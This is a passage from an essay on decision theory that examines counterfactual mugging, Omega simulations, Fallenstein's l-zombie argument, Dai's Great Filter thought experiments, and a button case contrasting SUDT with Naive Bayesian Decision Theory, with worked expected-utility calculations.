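Someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and someone who always refuses is certain to gain nothing. Payers therefore do better however the coin lands, whereas in Nesov's version the refuser can say that they do better only in a world that doesn't exist.

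An updater who evaluates acts causally still refuses. On heads, Omega has already worked out what you would have done on tails, so paying costs $100 and changes nothing else. The same reasoning applies on tails. The case is like an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, except that the players are you on heads and you on tails, and only one of them ever exists. Each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both pay.

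This shows that what you would have done if things had gone differently can matter even if you care only about the actual world, because in this game it affects how much money you actually have. But you can accept this and still update, provided you evaluate acts evidentially. Suppose the coin landed heads. Let q be the probability that you would have paid on tails, given that you pay now, and let r be the same probability given that you refuse now. Paying has an expected value of 10,000q − 100 dollars and refusing has an expected value of 10,000r dollars, so you should pay if q is more than 0.01 higher than r. Most people's choices on heads and tails are surely correlated far more strongly than that requires, since they have the same reasons in both situations. An evidential updater therefore pays, even though they are certain that the coin landed heads.

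The same person refuses in Nesov's version, where paying can't be a sign of getting the $10,000. The two choices are consistent, because the person pays in the symmetric game to get money for themselves.

Someone might object that the two choices need not match, because they follow different observations. Omega could make them less alike by asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. But paying is still better under evidential evaluation if q exceeds r by more than 0.02 on tails and, as before, 0.01 on heads, so even a loose connection between the choices is enough. If you thought your choices were unrelated, you would refuse under evidential evaluation too, and lose out just as the causal updater does. The symmetric game is therefore strong evidence against combining updating with causal evaluation. It is evidence against updating as such only if the link between your choices is cut almost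 completely, which is hard to imagine with two sides of a coin.

### Perhaps Omega is simulating you

So far, we have assumed that Omega predicts your choice without running a copy of you that faces the same choice. Some of the 2009 commenters dropped this assumption. If Omega predicts you by simulating you in full detail, the simulated person also hears that the coin landed tails and is asked for $100, and can't tell that they are in a simulation. You can't tell either, so you might be the simulated person, whose answer decides whether the real you gets $10,000.

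Cooper and colleagues show how this works in Newcomb's problem. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real agent or the predictor's simulation. If you are the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1 million in it. If you are real, taking only that box gets you $1,000 less than taking both. The expected payoff of taking one box is therefore higher by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, even if you count only what your choice causes.

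For the mugging, suppose that on heads Omega runs one simulation and puts the request to it, and that on tails it asks the real you and runs no simulation. Then exactly one person hears the request on either result, so hearing it tells you nothing about the coin. The probability that you are the simulation is 0.5. (A commenter who tried to calculate this probability got an answer of 2 and suspected a mistake.) Paying is worth

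0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

This equals the average before the toss, because with the simulation you also have a decision to make if the coin lands heads, and all three assumptions of the agreement proof now hold.

Omega might instead run the simulation before tossing the coin. Then only the simulation hears the request on heads, while both the simulation and the real you hear it on tails. The simulation's answer makes no difference on tails. If you treat all three possibilities as equally likely, paying is worth ($10,000 − $100)/3 = $3,300. If you give each side of the coin a probability of one half and split the tails half equally between the simulation and the real you, paying is worth $5,000 − $25 = $4,975. Philosophers disagree about which way of counting is right, but you should pay on either. The disagreement matters more for forgetful agents.

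These figures all assume that the simulated person cares about the real person's money. The simulation won't get the $10,000 itself, and Omega may switch it off as soon as it answers. Cooper and colleagues' calculation needs the same assumption, since the real agent collects the million. Someone who cared only about the individual now hearing the request would refuse, because paying does nothing for that individual. But a little concern for the real person is enough to change the answer. In the case with one simulation on heads, if you count the simulated $100 as a genuine loss, you should pay as long as a dollar for the real person is worth more than two cents of your own to you. If you care about the real person's money as your own, you should pay as long as the chance that you are the simulation is above 1 in 101.

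The argument has more trouble with Omega's honesty. If the coin landed heads, Omega would be falsely telling the simulated person that it landed tails. If Omega is honest with everyone it talks to, then hearing that the coin landed tails proves that you are real. Omega also doesn't have to simulate you, since it might know your principles well enough to work out your answer from them. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might still identify with the prediction, because anything certain to act exactly as you do may count as a copy of you. This seems implausible if the prediction is only a line in Omega's notes, with no simulated person deciding whether to pay.

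If you can't rule out being the simulation, you have a good reason to pay, and you can act on it without giving up updating. That reason doesn't apply if you know that you are real, so the argument doesn't answer Nesov's question in that case.

### Must you agree with your earlier self?

Much of the case for paying relies on what you would have wanted before the toss. In a blog post skeptical of updateless decision theory, DiGiovanni denies that this places any demand on you now. He draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's (2015) time-slice rationality. On this view, you yesterday and you today are different decision makers, with mostly the same values but different evidence. Your earlier self's wishes matter only as another person's might, if you needed to coordinate with them. Rationality requires you to do what is best from your present perspective, and your choices at different times can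 add up to a loss without any of those decision makers having been irrational.

DiGiovanni accepts that your earlier self can bind you, and should do so when that is worthwhile. But he thinks people confuse binding with intending. If you merely intend to do something later, you haven't made yourself do it, and your later self has no more duty to follow the intention than other people have to follow a social norm just because you endorsed it. If Omega sees that you intend to pay but would change your mind on tails, it gives you nothing on heads.

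DiGiovanni also answers a question that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises about Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, you would gladly rig a bomb to blow off your arm in town unless you paid the driver. Carlsmith asks why you shouldn't skip the bomb and simply pay. DiGiovanni imagines that your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in town. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. We wouldn't expect her to burn it just because you were once in danger, and DiGiovanni thinks the person who arrives in town is in the same position as the mother.

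Someone who would pay might say that they are choosing a policy, and that paying is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that this is true only according to the prior, which you no longer hold. Judging the policy by the prior anyway assumes that the updateless view is right. He allows that it could be reasonable to talk yourself into being updateless ahead of time. This concedes most of what the self-modification argument shows, but it gives you no reason to pay if you haven't already become updateless.

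Time-slice rationality is a good answer to the arguments from rewriting and binding, because they appeal to an earlier self. It helps a causal updater less in the symmetric game. There you make one choice at one time and gain nothing when you could have had $9,900, so a conflict between yesterday's decision and today's can't explain the result. Even if you count the you who would have seen the other side of the coin as another decision maker, that person never exists, and you still don't get the money.

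The view also gives up dynamic consistency, and with it the main justification for Bayesian updating. Its defenders can say instead that you should always believe what your current evidence supports, but the person who pays Omega accepts that too. To conclude that you should keep the $100, defenders must also assume that an act is rational only if it is best by your present beliefs, which is what the two sides disagree about.

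## A coin tossed before you were born

If you pay the mugger because your earlier self would have wanted you to, your reason depends on having had an earlier self who didn't know how the coin would land. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega has only just tossed the coin, so a few minutes ago you didn't know how it would land, though you hadn't heard of the game either. Fallenstein came up with a version in which nobody was ever in that position.

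### Everyone has always seen a blue sky

Omega tells you that it tossed its coin a million years ago. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have turned the sky green. The sky is blue, so the coin landed tails, and Omega asks you for the $100.

In April 2010, Fallenstein argued that you should refuse. At the time, Fallenstein thought the only good reason to pay was that you would have wanted to rewrite yourself into a payer beforehand. But you and every other human being have seen a blue sky all your lives, so everyone has always had enough information to work out that they gain nothing by paying in this game. Nobody ever had an incentive to become a payer, so you may as well keep the $100.

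A later post, *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, describes a kind of self-modification that gives the same answer. You can't foresee every decision problem, so you make one general commitment to act in whatever way you would have wanted to commit to if you had known about the problem at the time. Someone who makes this commitment at the age of twenty will pay if Omega tosses its coin a week later, but will refuse in the blue-sky case because they had already seen the sky when they made the commitment.

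One weakness of the 2010 argument is that you know the color of the sky long before Omega explains what it implies, as a commenter on one of Fallenstein's later posts pointed out. If you had known only that Omega ties the color of the sky to its coin, and had thought blue equally likely to go with heads or tails, a general policy of paying would have been worth $4,950 on average on evidential evaluation, provided you would act the same under either color. The 2010 argument works only if we imagine that your earlier self knew the rule as well as the color.

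Fallenstein changed sides in 2014 for a different reason, which has to do with people who don't exist.

### People who could have existed

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being with an ordinary human body and brain that does everything people do, including saying "I think, therefore I am", but isn't conscious. Fallenstein adapted the idea to define an l-zombie, short for "logical zombie", as a person who could have existed but doesn't. You can think of an l-zombie as a computer program that would compute all of a certain person's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", if anyone ran it. Nobody ever does, so by assumption there is no consciousness.

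Fallenstein didn't claim that l-zombies exist, and thought they probably don't. But if they do, how do you know that you aren't one? You could answer that you are having experiences and an l-zombie has none, but the l-zombie's program contains the same answer.

If you refuse to count your own experience as evidence, you have to conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie. Unless the universe is unimaginably large, it contains only a tiny fraction of the people who are mathematically possible. You can't avoid this conclusion by pointing out that our universe seems to follow simple laws, which might make it likely to exist. Some possible program starts with you remembering evidence for simple laws that don't hold. And even if the laws are simple, your only evidence that they would produce you is that you exist, which you have refused to use.

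Fallenstein found this conclusion unacceptable and looked for a way to justify "I think, therefore I am" as a rule. If everyone follows the rule, only the l-zombies reach a false conclusion, and nobody experiences their thoughts. Every conclusion that anyone actually experiences is therefore true, so the rule does no harm, and Fallenstein provisionally endorsed it.

The same defense usually applies to acting on the rule, because nothing happens as a result of what an l-zombie would decide to have for breakfast. But the defense depends on l-zombies having no influence on the real world, and in the blue-sky mugging they have some.

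### When an l-zombie's choice has effects

The biased-coin version of the mugging shows this most clearly, because humanity's survival is at stake. In the version with money, the $10,000 would go to someone who grew up under a green sky, and you might care less about that person than about yourself. The biased coin landed heads, so answering H saves humanity, while answering T would have saved it on tails, which was far more likely. Fallenstein added that the toss happened a million years ago, and that on tails Omega would have turned the star system Alpha Centauri purple.

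You have always known that Alpha Centauri isn't purple. If it were purple, you, with your memories of an ordinary Alpha Centauri, would never have existed, and so would have been an l-zombie. But Omega would still have predicted what you would say and acted on it.

| Coin | Prior probability | Do you exist? | If your answer is H | If your answer is T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.001 | Yes | Humanity survives | Humanity dies |
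| Tails | 0.999 | No, you are an l-zombie | Humanity dies | Humanity survives |

Suppose you reason that you exist, so the coin landed heads, so you should say H. The l-zombie has the same program as you, which contains the same reasoning, so Omega predicts H. If the coin landed tails, humanity then dies because of what a nonexistent person would have inferred. You can't make only real people reason this way. Updating on your own existence therefore leads you to follow the policy that is far worse by the prior.

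Fallenstein concluded that T is most likely the correct answer, even for a coin tossed long before anyone was born. This was one part of the change of mind, and the other came from cases where your choice affects whether you exist.

The old coin was never a problem for SUDT, because its formula doesn't depend on when Omega tossed the coin or whether you are conscious in the tails world. The l-zombie argument is for people who think these things matter. It shows that updating isn't harmless in this case, so it can't be defended on that ground.

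But you could defend updating another way, by saying that having experiences is reason enough to believe you exist, whatever an unreal person would conclude. And, as in Nesov's version, you can still refuse if you care only about the actual world, where the person who says H has saved everyone. So the argument answers the position Fallenstein held in 2010, when Fallenstein accepted paying for a coin tossed tomorrow and needed a reason to treat an old coin differently, but it is much less persuasive to someone who wouldn't pay in either case.

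### Saying T and being sad about it

Fallenstein still used updated probabilities for beliefs. If the prior always gives you the right action, you don't need a posterior to choose one, and Fallenstein expected that a well-designed AI would give "I compute, therefore I am" no fundamental role in its decisions. But people also want to know what the world is like, for its own sake. For that purpose, the original defense of updating still works, because everyone who exists and concludes that the coin landed heads is right.

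This leads to the odd conclusion that the right response is to say T and be deeply sad. Fallenstein advised against cheering yourself up afterwards with the thought that you have very probably saved humanity, because nobody ever has good reason to enjoy having said T. If the coin landed heads, a real person would be feeling cheerful while humanity is about to be destroyed. If it landed tails, humanity is safe, but the person who would have been cheerful is an l-zombie and feels nothing.

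The advice is consistent, since Omega's prediction concerns only what you say, and your mood can follow your beliefs without changing anyone's fate.

### Is a late Great Filter good news?

The 2010 argument was partly a reply to Wei Dai, and their disagreement was about the end of humanity. We see no sign of alien civilizations spreading through space, although the universe has had plenty of room and time for them. Robin Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* infers that something must usually stop dead matter from developing that far, and calls this obstacle the Great Filter. The filter may lie behind us, for instance if life hardly ever starts, or it may lie ahead. Hanson concludes that evidence of life elsewhere would probably be bad news, because the easier it was to reach our stage, the worse our prospects are. For the same reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that probes would find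 Mars completely sterile.

In *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010), Dai disputed this with two thought experiments. In the first, Omega will apply a filter to humanity either in one minute or in five years, by tossing a fair coin and wiping everyone out on heads. You will choose the date one day before the five years are up, and Omega predicts your choice now. Today you want the late date, because it gives everyone five more years with probability one half. But your later self might reason that they are still alive, so if the filter was early, they have already survived it. They would then prefer the early date.

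In the second, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago, predicted whether you would press a button, and tossed a fair coin. On tails, it did nothing. On heads, it destroyed the Earth at once if it predicted that you wouldn't press, and otherwise set the device to destroy the Earth immediately after you press.

Let h be the value of human history up to now and f the value of the future if humanity survives. Under the prior, a policy of pressing is worth h + f/2, because history happens either way and the future happens only on tails. A policy of not pressing is worth (h + f)/2, because on heads there is neither history nor future. Pressing is better by h/2, so you should press as long as history has been worth having. But anyone who updates will not press, because history has already happened and pressing can only put the future at risk.

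Dai thought the two cases had the same structure. A commenter replied that in the first case you could commit to the late date beforehand, but in the second you never had the chance. Fallenstein relied on this distinction in 2010 and gave it up in 2014, when the l-zombie argument removed the need for an earlier self. If the Earth was destroyed a million years ago, you are an l-zombie, and humanity lost its history because you refused to press.

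So Fallenstein came to agree with Dai that you should press. Dai had also inferred that if you would choose a late filter over an early one, it makes no sense to be disappointed on learning that the filter is late. Fallenstein still rejected this, holding that you should press the button but shouldn't be happy about doing so, or about hearing that the Great Filter is later than you thought.

Fallenstein seems right about this. One of Dai's commenters defined bad news as news that lowers your expected utility, given everything else you know. Suppose you believe that humanity has a 90% chance of a good future, and then learn of a filter ahead that reduces it to 50%. Your estimate of the value of everything falls from h + 0.9f to h + 0.5f. The h stays the same because you already knew that history had happened. But when you choose a policy for the button, h can change, because one of the policies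 might prevent history from happening. So judging a choice and judging a piece of news can give different answers. Another commenter gave a more ordinary example. Going to the doctor about a suspicious headache is a good decision, even if finding out that you have a brain tumor is bad news.

In the discussion, Dai conceded that he didn't really know why people divide news into good and bad, and that his claim might just reflect his confusion about this. The dispute didn't affect what he thought people should do about the filter. He agreed that we could justify putting a lot of resources into preventing a late filter, because universes with late filters contain more copies of us.

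### Can a program that never runs be wrong?

Many commenters on Fallenstein's argument thought it went wrong earlier, by letting l-zombies do things. A working calculator that nobody ever switches on will never display the sum of 6 and 9. Similarly, the critics argued, a program that nobody runs has no output. It would have one if someone ran it, but that output would no longer belong to an l-zombie.

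The usual reply was that a function has a value whether or not anyone has worked it out. The number pi has a googolth digit (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), although nobody may know what it is. One critic answered that pi is the same whether or not we calculate it, while some facts about a program, such as whether it has ever produced any output, depend on whether someone runs it. That is true, but Omega needs to know only what the program would output, and even the critics accepted that there is a fact about that. Statisticians often ask this kind of question, such as how much a field would have yielded with a different fertilizer.

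Some commenters doubted that Omega could find out without running the program. They argued that working out every step a program would take amounts to running it. One imagined a man who claims that his software doesn't run JavaScript programs, but only calculates what their results would be if something ran them. Others replied that you can often predict a result without going through the steps. If a program has turned 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, you can guess what it will do with 10,000. Omega might likewise predict your answer from things you have written. If it can't, and has to run you in full, then you aren't an l-zombie on tails, and the possibility that you are a simulation gives you a reason to say T.

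Another objection is to the idea that l-zombies wrongly conclude that they exist. Anyone who says "I exist" must exist to say it, so it is hard to see how the statement could be false. According to one commenter, Fallenstein had mixed two imaginary situations. The l-zombie says "I exist" only if someone runs its program, which makes the statement true. If nobody runs the program, the l-zombie doesn't exist and says nothing.

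This objection works against Fallenstein's wording of the argument. If nobody is there on tails, nobody there is mistaken, and you have no reason to worry that you might be that person. The simulation argument does give you that worry, because a simulated person would exist. But you can restate Fallenstein's argument without mentioning mistakes. Given a particular history and announcement from Omega, a particular program has either H or T as its answer. You are running that program, and on tails Omega acts on the same answer. If the answer is H, humanity dies on tails, whether or not anyone there believed anything false.

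The restated argument is sound, but it is now little more than the claim that T belongs to the better policy. Fallenstein's version was persuasive partly because it pictured a person just like you getting things wrong, and the objection rules out that picture.

### If everyone exists somewhere

Fallenstein doubted that there are l-zombies because the universe may well be infinite in space, and an infinite universe would probably contain every physically possible human brain. Several more speculative theories, including the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, support the same conclusion. Every possible person would then exist, but some would be much rarer than others. Fallenstein thought l-zombies were useful mainly as a simplified model of this situation.

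To see how the argument carries over, suppose Omega plays the biased-coin game in a vast number of distant regions, and the coin lands heads in one region out of every thousand. Each heads region contains someone exactly like you. In the tails regions, Alpha Centauri is purple, and someone with your memories appears only by a freak accident, in one region out of a billion. If you weight regions by how many people like you they contain, the probability that yours is a tails region is about one in a million. An updater is practically certain of heads and says H. But Omega acts on that answer in every region, so humanity dies out in 999 of every thousand.

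Your counterparts in the tails regions now exist, though there are very few of them, so they can believe something false in the ordinary sense. The objection about people who never speak no longer applies. The people who live or die in those regions are real too, so you can't dismiss them as hypothetical.

In this setting, you may be able to say T without giving up updating. If you evaluate acts evidentially and care about people in other regions as much as those in your own, saying T is very bad news about your own region and very good news about 999 others. You will therefore say T, even though you are almost certain that everyone around you will die. A causal updater will still say H, because nothing you do here affects a distant region. An evidential updater who cares only about the people nearby will also say H.

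## A button you receive only if your choice was predicted

The l-zombie argument was one of Fallenstein's two reasons for coming to favor paying. The other was a case in which updating looks much worse than it does in the mugging. Someone who refuses to pay Omega at least keeps $100 and can point out that the coin did land tails, but in this case someone who updates accepts a loss that benefits nobody.

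### The button

You wake up in 2100, and Omega tells you that it kidnapped you and some of your friends in 2014 and kept you all in suspended animation. Omega hands you a box with a red button on it. Pressing the button will make you worse off and do nothing else. Omega explains that either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has wiped itself out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, Omega would still have woken you today, but you wouldn't have received the button. If humanity is gone, you and your friends are the last people alive, and Omega won't let you restart it.

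In Fallenstein's original version, the penalty for pressing the button was horrific. After a reader objected, Fallenstein apologized and agreed that any small loss, such as paying $1, would have made the same point. A small loss also makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

An updater might reason as follows. Omega is almost always right. So if I press, Omega almost certainly predicted that I would, and since I have the button, humanity must have flourished. If I don't press, by the same reasoning humanity is almost certainly extinct. Humanity's survival is worth a small loss, so I should press.

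Fallenstein thought this was plainly wrong, because your decision doesn't affect whether humanity survived. It affects only whether Omega gives you the button and whether you suffer the loss.

### Four worlds and two answers

Suppose survival and extinction have equal prior probability, and Omega's prediction is wrong with probability e = 0.01 whether or not humanity survived. Survival is worth R = 1,000, extinction is worth 0, and pressing the button lowers the outcome's value by 1. There are then four possible worlds.

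| World | Prior probability | If your policy is to press | If your policy is not to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives, Omega is right | 0.495 | Button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
| Humanity survives, Omega is wrong | 0.005 | No button, 1,000 | Button, 1,000 |
| Humanity dies out, Omega is right | 0.495 | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Humanity dies out, Omega is wrong | 0.005 | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

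SUDT averages each of the last two columns by the prior:

EU(press) = 0.495 × 999 + 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.495 × 0 + 0.005 × (−1) = 499.5

EU(don't press) = 0.495 × 1,000 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 500

SUDT therefore recommends not pressing. The difference of 0.5 is the cost of pressing multiplied by the probability that a presser gets the button.

You can reach the same answer without the probabilities. In every row of the table, not pressing is at least as good as pressing, and in two rows it is better. In the mugging, by contrast, paying is better on heads and worse on tails, and an updater can say that the heads world no longer matters. Here, whichever worlds you ignore, pressing never does better than not pressing, as long as you ignore the same worlds for both policies.

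Fallenstein formalized the updater's reasoning as Naive Bayesian Decision Theory, or NBDT. Unlike SUDT, it needs a function m(ω, π), which equals 1 if you exist in world ω as the person making the decision when your policy is π, and 0 if you don't. (It can also take values in between, for theories on which some experiences are more real than others.) In the button case, m is 1 in the cells marked "Button" and 0 in the others. You are alive in all four worlds, but under any given policy, you have the button and decide whether to press it in only two of them.

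NBDT then applies Bayes' rule separately for each policy:

P(ω | s, π) = P(ω) × m(ω, π) / Σ over all worlds ω′ of P(ω′) × m(ω′, π)

It scores each policy by its expected utility under that policy's own posterior, and recommends the policy with the higher score. If you press, the worlds that contain you with the button have a total prior probability of 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5, and humanity survives in 0.495/0.5 = 99% of them. If you don't press, the total is again 0.5, but humanity survives in only 1% of them. So

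NBDT(press) = 0.99 × 999 + 0.01 × (−1) = 989

NBDT(don't press) = 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10.

In general, pressing scores (1 − e)R − 1 and not pressing scores eR. With these numbers, pressing scores far higher, so NBDT presses, as if doing so would save humanity. It would press as long as the loss from pressing was below 980, on a scale where the whole future of humanity is worth 1,000.

### What the update goes wrong on

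The button case breaks the assumption that your choice doesn't affect which situation arises. The other two assumptions of the agreement result hold. There is at most one decision in each world, and if you don't get the button, your payoff is the fate of humanity, which doesn't depend on what you would have done. In the proof, we sorted worlds into groups by situation and improved the choice in each group separately. But here the group of worlds in which you hold the button changes with your policy. Humanity survives in almost all of these worlds if your policy is to press, and in almost none of them otherwise.

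Suppose this happens on 2,000 planets, half with someone who would press and half with someone who wouldn't. Humanity survives on 500 planets in each half. Among the pressers, Omega gives the button to 495 people on surviving planets and 5 on dead ones. Among the others, it gives the button to 5 people on surviving planets and 495 on dead ones. Nearly all the pressers who hold buttons therefore live on planets where humanity survived, but their pressing only affected who got a button and didn't save any planets.

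NBDT's mistake is like judging a clinic by its patients' survival rate when the clinic turns away everyone who is seriously ill. The rate is accurate, but you can't tell from it whether the clinic helps anyone.

NBDT's probabilities are sound when treated as beliefs. A person who has just pressed the button is right to be 99% sure that humanity survived. NBDT goes wrong when it uses those beliefs to compare the two options, because each option gets its own posterior, computed from a different set of worlds. This comparison combines evidential evaluation with updating on having the button. Someone who updates but evaluates causally doesn't press.

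### One-boxers and smokers

One reader of Fallenstein's post still thought pressing was right, at least for anyone who takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The comparison has some force, because in both cases your choice is strong evidence about something valuable that you can no longer change. One-boxers point out that they end up rich, and pressers could similarly point out that, among people with buttons, they average 989 and everyone else averages 10.

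The reply was to ask which policy you should commit to before the story begins. In Newcomb's problem, committing early to taking one box causes Omega to put $1 million in it. In the button case, committing to press only changes the circumstances in which Omega gives you the button, and makes sure you suffer the loss when it does. It doesn't make humanity any more likely to survive.

A similar table for Newcomb's problem confirms the difference. It has one row for a correct prediction and another for a wrong one. In the first row, which has a probability of 0.99, taking one box gets $1 million and taking both gets only $1,000. Taking both is better only in the other row. So a one-boxer who compares policies by the prior has a good reason to take one box but no reason to press the button.

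But people may also one-box because they think you should choose the act that would be the best news, given all your evidence. In Newcomb's problem, this agrees with comparing policies, because before you choose, you observe nothing that depends on your choice. In the button case, you observe that you have the button before you choose, so the two reasons give different answers. So the reader was right about people who one-box because it would be good news.

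Such a person could use an argument from Schwarz to dismiss the question about early commitment. He argues that if you bound yourself to one-boxing before the prediction, you will take one box when the time comes, but you will be blindly carrying out a plan, not deciding to. He thinks nobody can rationally decide to one-box, though a rational agent might end up one-boxing. Someone with the button could likewise say that it was best to become a person who doesn't press, but that pressing is still the rational decision now.

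The trouble with this defense is that the button case doesn't reward irrationality. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can say that Omega rewards people for having an irrational disposition, so it is no surprise that the disposition is worth having. In the button case, Omega gives nobody anything for being disposed not to press. That disposition is better only because it spares you the loss from pressing. People who commit early to not pressing do so because they expect that they would otherwise give something up for nothing, which is a strange thing to expect of a rational decision.

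Another reader asked whether the button differs in principle from the smoking lesion, a standard problem for evidential evaluation. Suppose that smoking is harmless and you would enjoy it, but some people are born with a lesion that causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than other people. If you treat the decision to smoke as a sign that you have the lesion, smoking may rank below not smoking under evidential evaluation, even though not smoking can't remove the lesion.

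The discussion of *On the Smoking Lesion, P(Cancer|Smoking) != P(Cancer), by hypothesis* includes a common defense of evidential evaluation, which relies on the fact that you can observe your own tastes. Suppose most people with the lesion find smoking pleasant, most people without it find smoking disgusting, and the lesion affects whether people smoke only through this taste. Noticing that you like smoking is then evidence that you have the lesion, and going on to smoke adds no further evidence. An evidential reasoner who likes smoking therefore smokes.

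The same defense might sometimes work for the button. If Omega predicted your choice from an inclination that you can feel before you choose, feeling it would tell you what Omega predicted and so what happened to humanity. Pressing would give you no further evidence about this, so you wouldn't press. But Omega is supposed to predict your final choice, including any last-minute change of mind, and you can't observe that choice before you make it.

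The two problems also differ in principle because their correlations appear at different stages. Smoking and cancer are correlated in the population before you observe anything about yourself. Under the prior, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving whether or not you are a presser, as in the example of the 2,000 planets. Pressing and survival become correlated only when you restrict attention to people who have the button. An evidential reasoner who hasn't updated on having the button therefore won't press, but might still refuse to smoke, so evidential evaluation alone can cause trouble in the lesion problem but not in the button problem.

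### Adam and the wounded deer

Philosophers had already noticed that updating on your own existence can make you seem to have magical powers. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001), the apparent powers come from the self-sampling assumption, a rule for self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when you are. Under this rule, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, which in these cases includes everyone who will ever live.

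Suppose Adam and Eve are the first two people, and they know that if they have a child, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants. In one case, Serpent's Advice, a snake tells them not to worry about pregnancy. If Eve has a child, Adam and Eve will be 2 people out of, say, 10 billion, and a random person would have only a 1 in 5 billion chance of being one of them. If she doesn't, they are the only people who will ever exist, and that chance is 1. Even if the ordinary risk of pregnancy is one half, Bayes' rule lowers it to about 1 in 5 billion.

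In Lazy Adam, the couple have a sure way to have a child. Adam doesn't feel like hunting, so they resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The ordinary chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000. But if no deer comes, there will be 10 billion people, and Adam's early position among them would be an enormous coincidence. The self-sampling assumption therefore puts the chance that no deer comes at about 2 in a million, so Adam can wait for the deer instead of hunting. The couple can also apply this method to the past, by resolving to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top of a deck that Adam has already shuffled.

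Bostrom denies that Adam would have any such power. Adam would have good reason to expect a deer, but he would be wrong. Someone outside the relevant group of observers would give the deer its ordinary chance of 1 in 10,000. Given Adam's evidence, his resolution indicates that a deer will come but doesn't cause it to, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. Adam is also in a very unusual position, and any rule for reasoning with probabilities will mislead some of the people who use it. If 90 of 100 prisoners are in blue cells and everyone bets on blue, 10 will lose even though the rule is sound.

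Bostrom also describes a version that a future government could try. Astronomers give a dangerous burst of gamma rays a 90% chance of striking. The government resolves that if the burst comes, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever live by a large factor. If the factor is 1,000, the self-sampling assumption lowers the chance of the burst to just under 1%. Bostrom says that non-causal decision theories would recommend the plan if the burst would be bad enough. This looks a lot like pressing the button, since in both cases you accept a loss, or promise to, because doing so is a sign that a disaster didn't or won't happen.

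Joe Carlsmith uses cases of this kind to argue against the self-sampling assumption. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a puppy that you can't reach. You can press a button that creates a trillion people, and you resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. The self-sampling assumption implies that you should now expect the boulder to swerve. Carlsmith objects to this trick because he thinks it wouldn't work, not because he objects in general to acting on correlations that aren't causal. If a nearly infallible predictor had put a force field around the puppy only if it expected you to press a button, he would be happy to press.

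By that standard, you shouldn't press Omega's button either, since pressers live in surviving worlds no more often than other people do. But the problem remains even if you give up the self-sampling assumption. Carlsmith prefers the self-indication assumption, which favors worlds in proportion to how many people in them are in exactly your situation. In the button case, each world contains either one such person or none, so the self-indication assumption gives the same 99% as NBDT.

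The two cases also differ in how often the resulting beliefs are true. If many Adams tried the trick in many Edens, nearly all of them would be wrong to expect a deer. People who press Omega's button and conclude that humanity survived are right 99% of the time. The self-sampling assumption may well be a bad way to form beliefs, but a rule that forms good beliefs can still lead you to press the button.

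Some people defend combining this way of updating with evidential evaluation. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) describes such rules as ways of forming beliefs about what the world is like, given that "I" make a certain observation. On this view, you can accept NBDT's 99% without having decided what to do with the button. Defenders of the combination still need to explain why you should act on a correlation that exists only because Omega chose who gets a button.

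### Keeping every world you might have been in

Perhaps NBDT is a bad way to extend updating to cases where your choice affects whether you exist. Ordinary examples of Bayes' rule don't cover such cases, so there may be a better way. NBDT excludes a world whenever you wouldn't exist there under the policy it is scoring. Fallenstein considered excluding a world only if you wouldn't exist there whatever your policy.

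This gives the right answer for the button. Each row of the table has one cell marked "Button", so in every world there is a policy under which you receive the button. You therefore exclude no worlds, keep the prior, and get SUDT's scores of 499.5 for pressing and 500 for not pressing.

Fallenstein dismissed the repair as very ad hoc and pointed out that its answer could depend on which actions you consider. For example, take the biased coin and Alpha Centauri again, but suppose Omega tells you only the rules, and you work out from the star system's ordinary color that the coin landed heads. If you can only say H or T, you don't exist on tails under either policy, so the repair excludes tails, and by its reasoning you should say H. Now suppose you could also sing a song, and that if Omega had predicted this, it would have left Alpha Centauri alone on tails as well. Omega destroys the world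 if you sing, however the coin landed, so you don't intend to sing. But because you would exist on tails under the singing policy, the repair now keeps the tails world, with its prior probability of 0.999, and by its reasoning you should say T. If Omega then forbids singing, you should go back to H.

It is hard to believe that the fate of humanity should depend on whether you are allowed to sing a song you would never sing. So Fallenstein's objection is about more than elegance.

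Still, in the other cases so far, the repair gives the answers many people would give. In Nesov's mugging, you are never asked for money on heads, whatever your policy, so the repair excludes heads and you keep your $100. In Parfit's hitchhiker, you would reach town if you were going to pay, so the repair doesn't exclude the possibility of dying in the desert, and you pay the driver. Someone who wants to pay the driver, refuse Omega and leave the button alone could start from this repair and look for a principled way to decide which options count.

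### Counting worlds without you as zero

Fallenstein found another possibility much more principled. Perhaps updating isn't really about ruling out worlds as impossible. It might mean that you don't care what happens in worlds where you don't exist. Pseudo-Bayesian Decision Theory, or PBDT, keeps the prior probabilities but gives every such world a utility of zero:

PBDT(π) = Σ over all worlds ω of P(ω) × m(ω, π) × u(o(ω, π))

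A commenter on *SUDT* suggested something similar. The commenter separated outcomes in your own world from outcomes in worlds you don't inhabit, and supposed that you don't care whether the latter are good or bad. You will then say H in the biased-coin mugging, even if you follow SUDT.

In ordinary cases, PBDT gives the same advice as updating. To see why, write D(π) for the total prior probability of the worlds in which you exist if your policy is π:

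D(π) = Σ over all worlds ω of P(ω) × m(ω, π)

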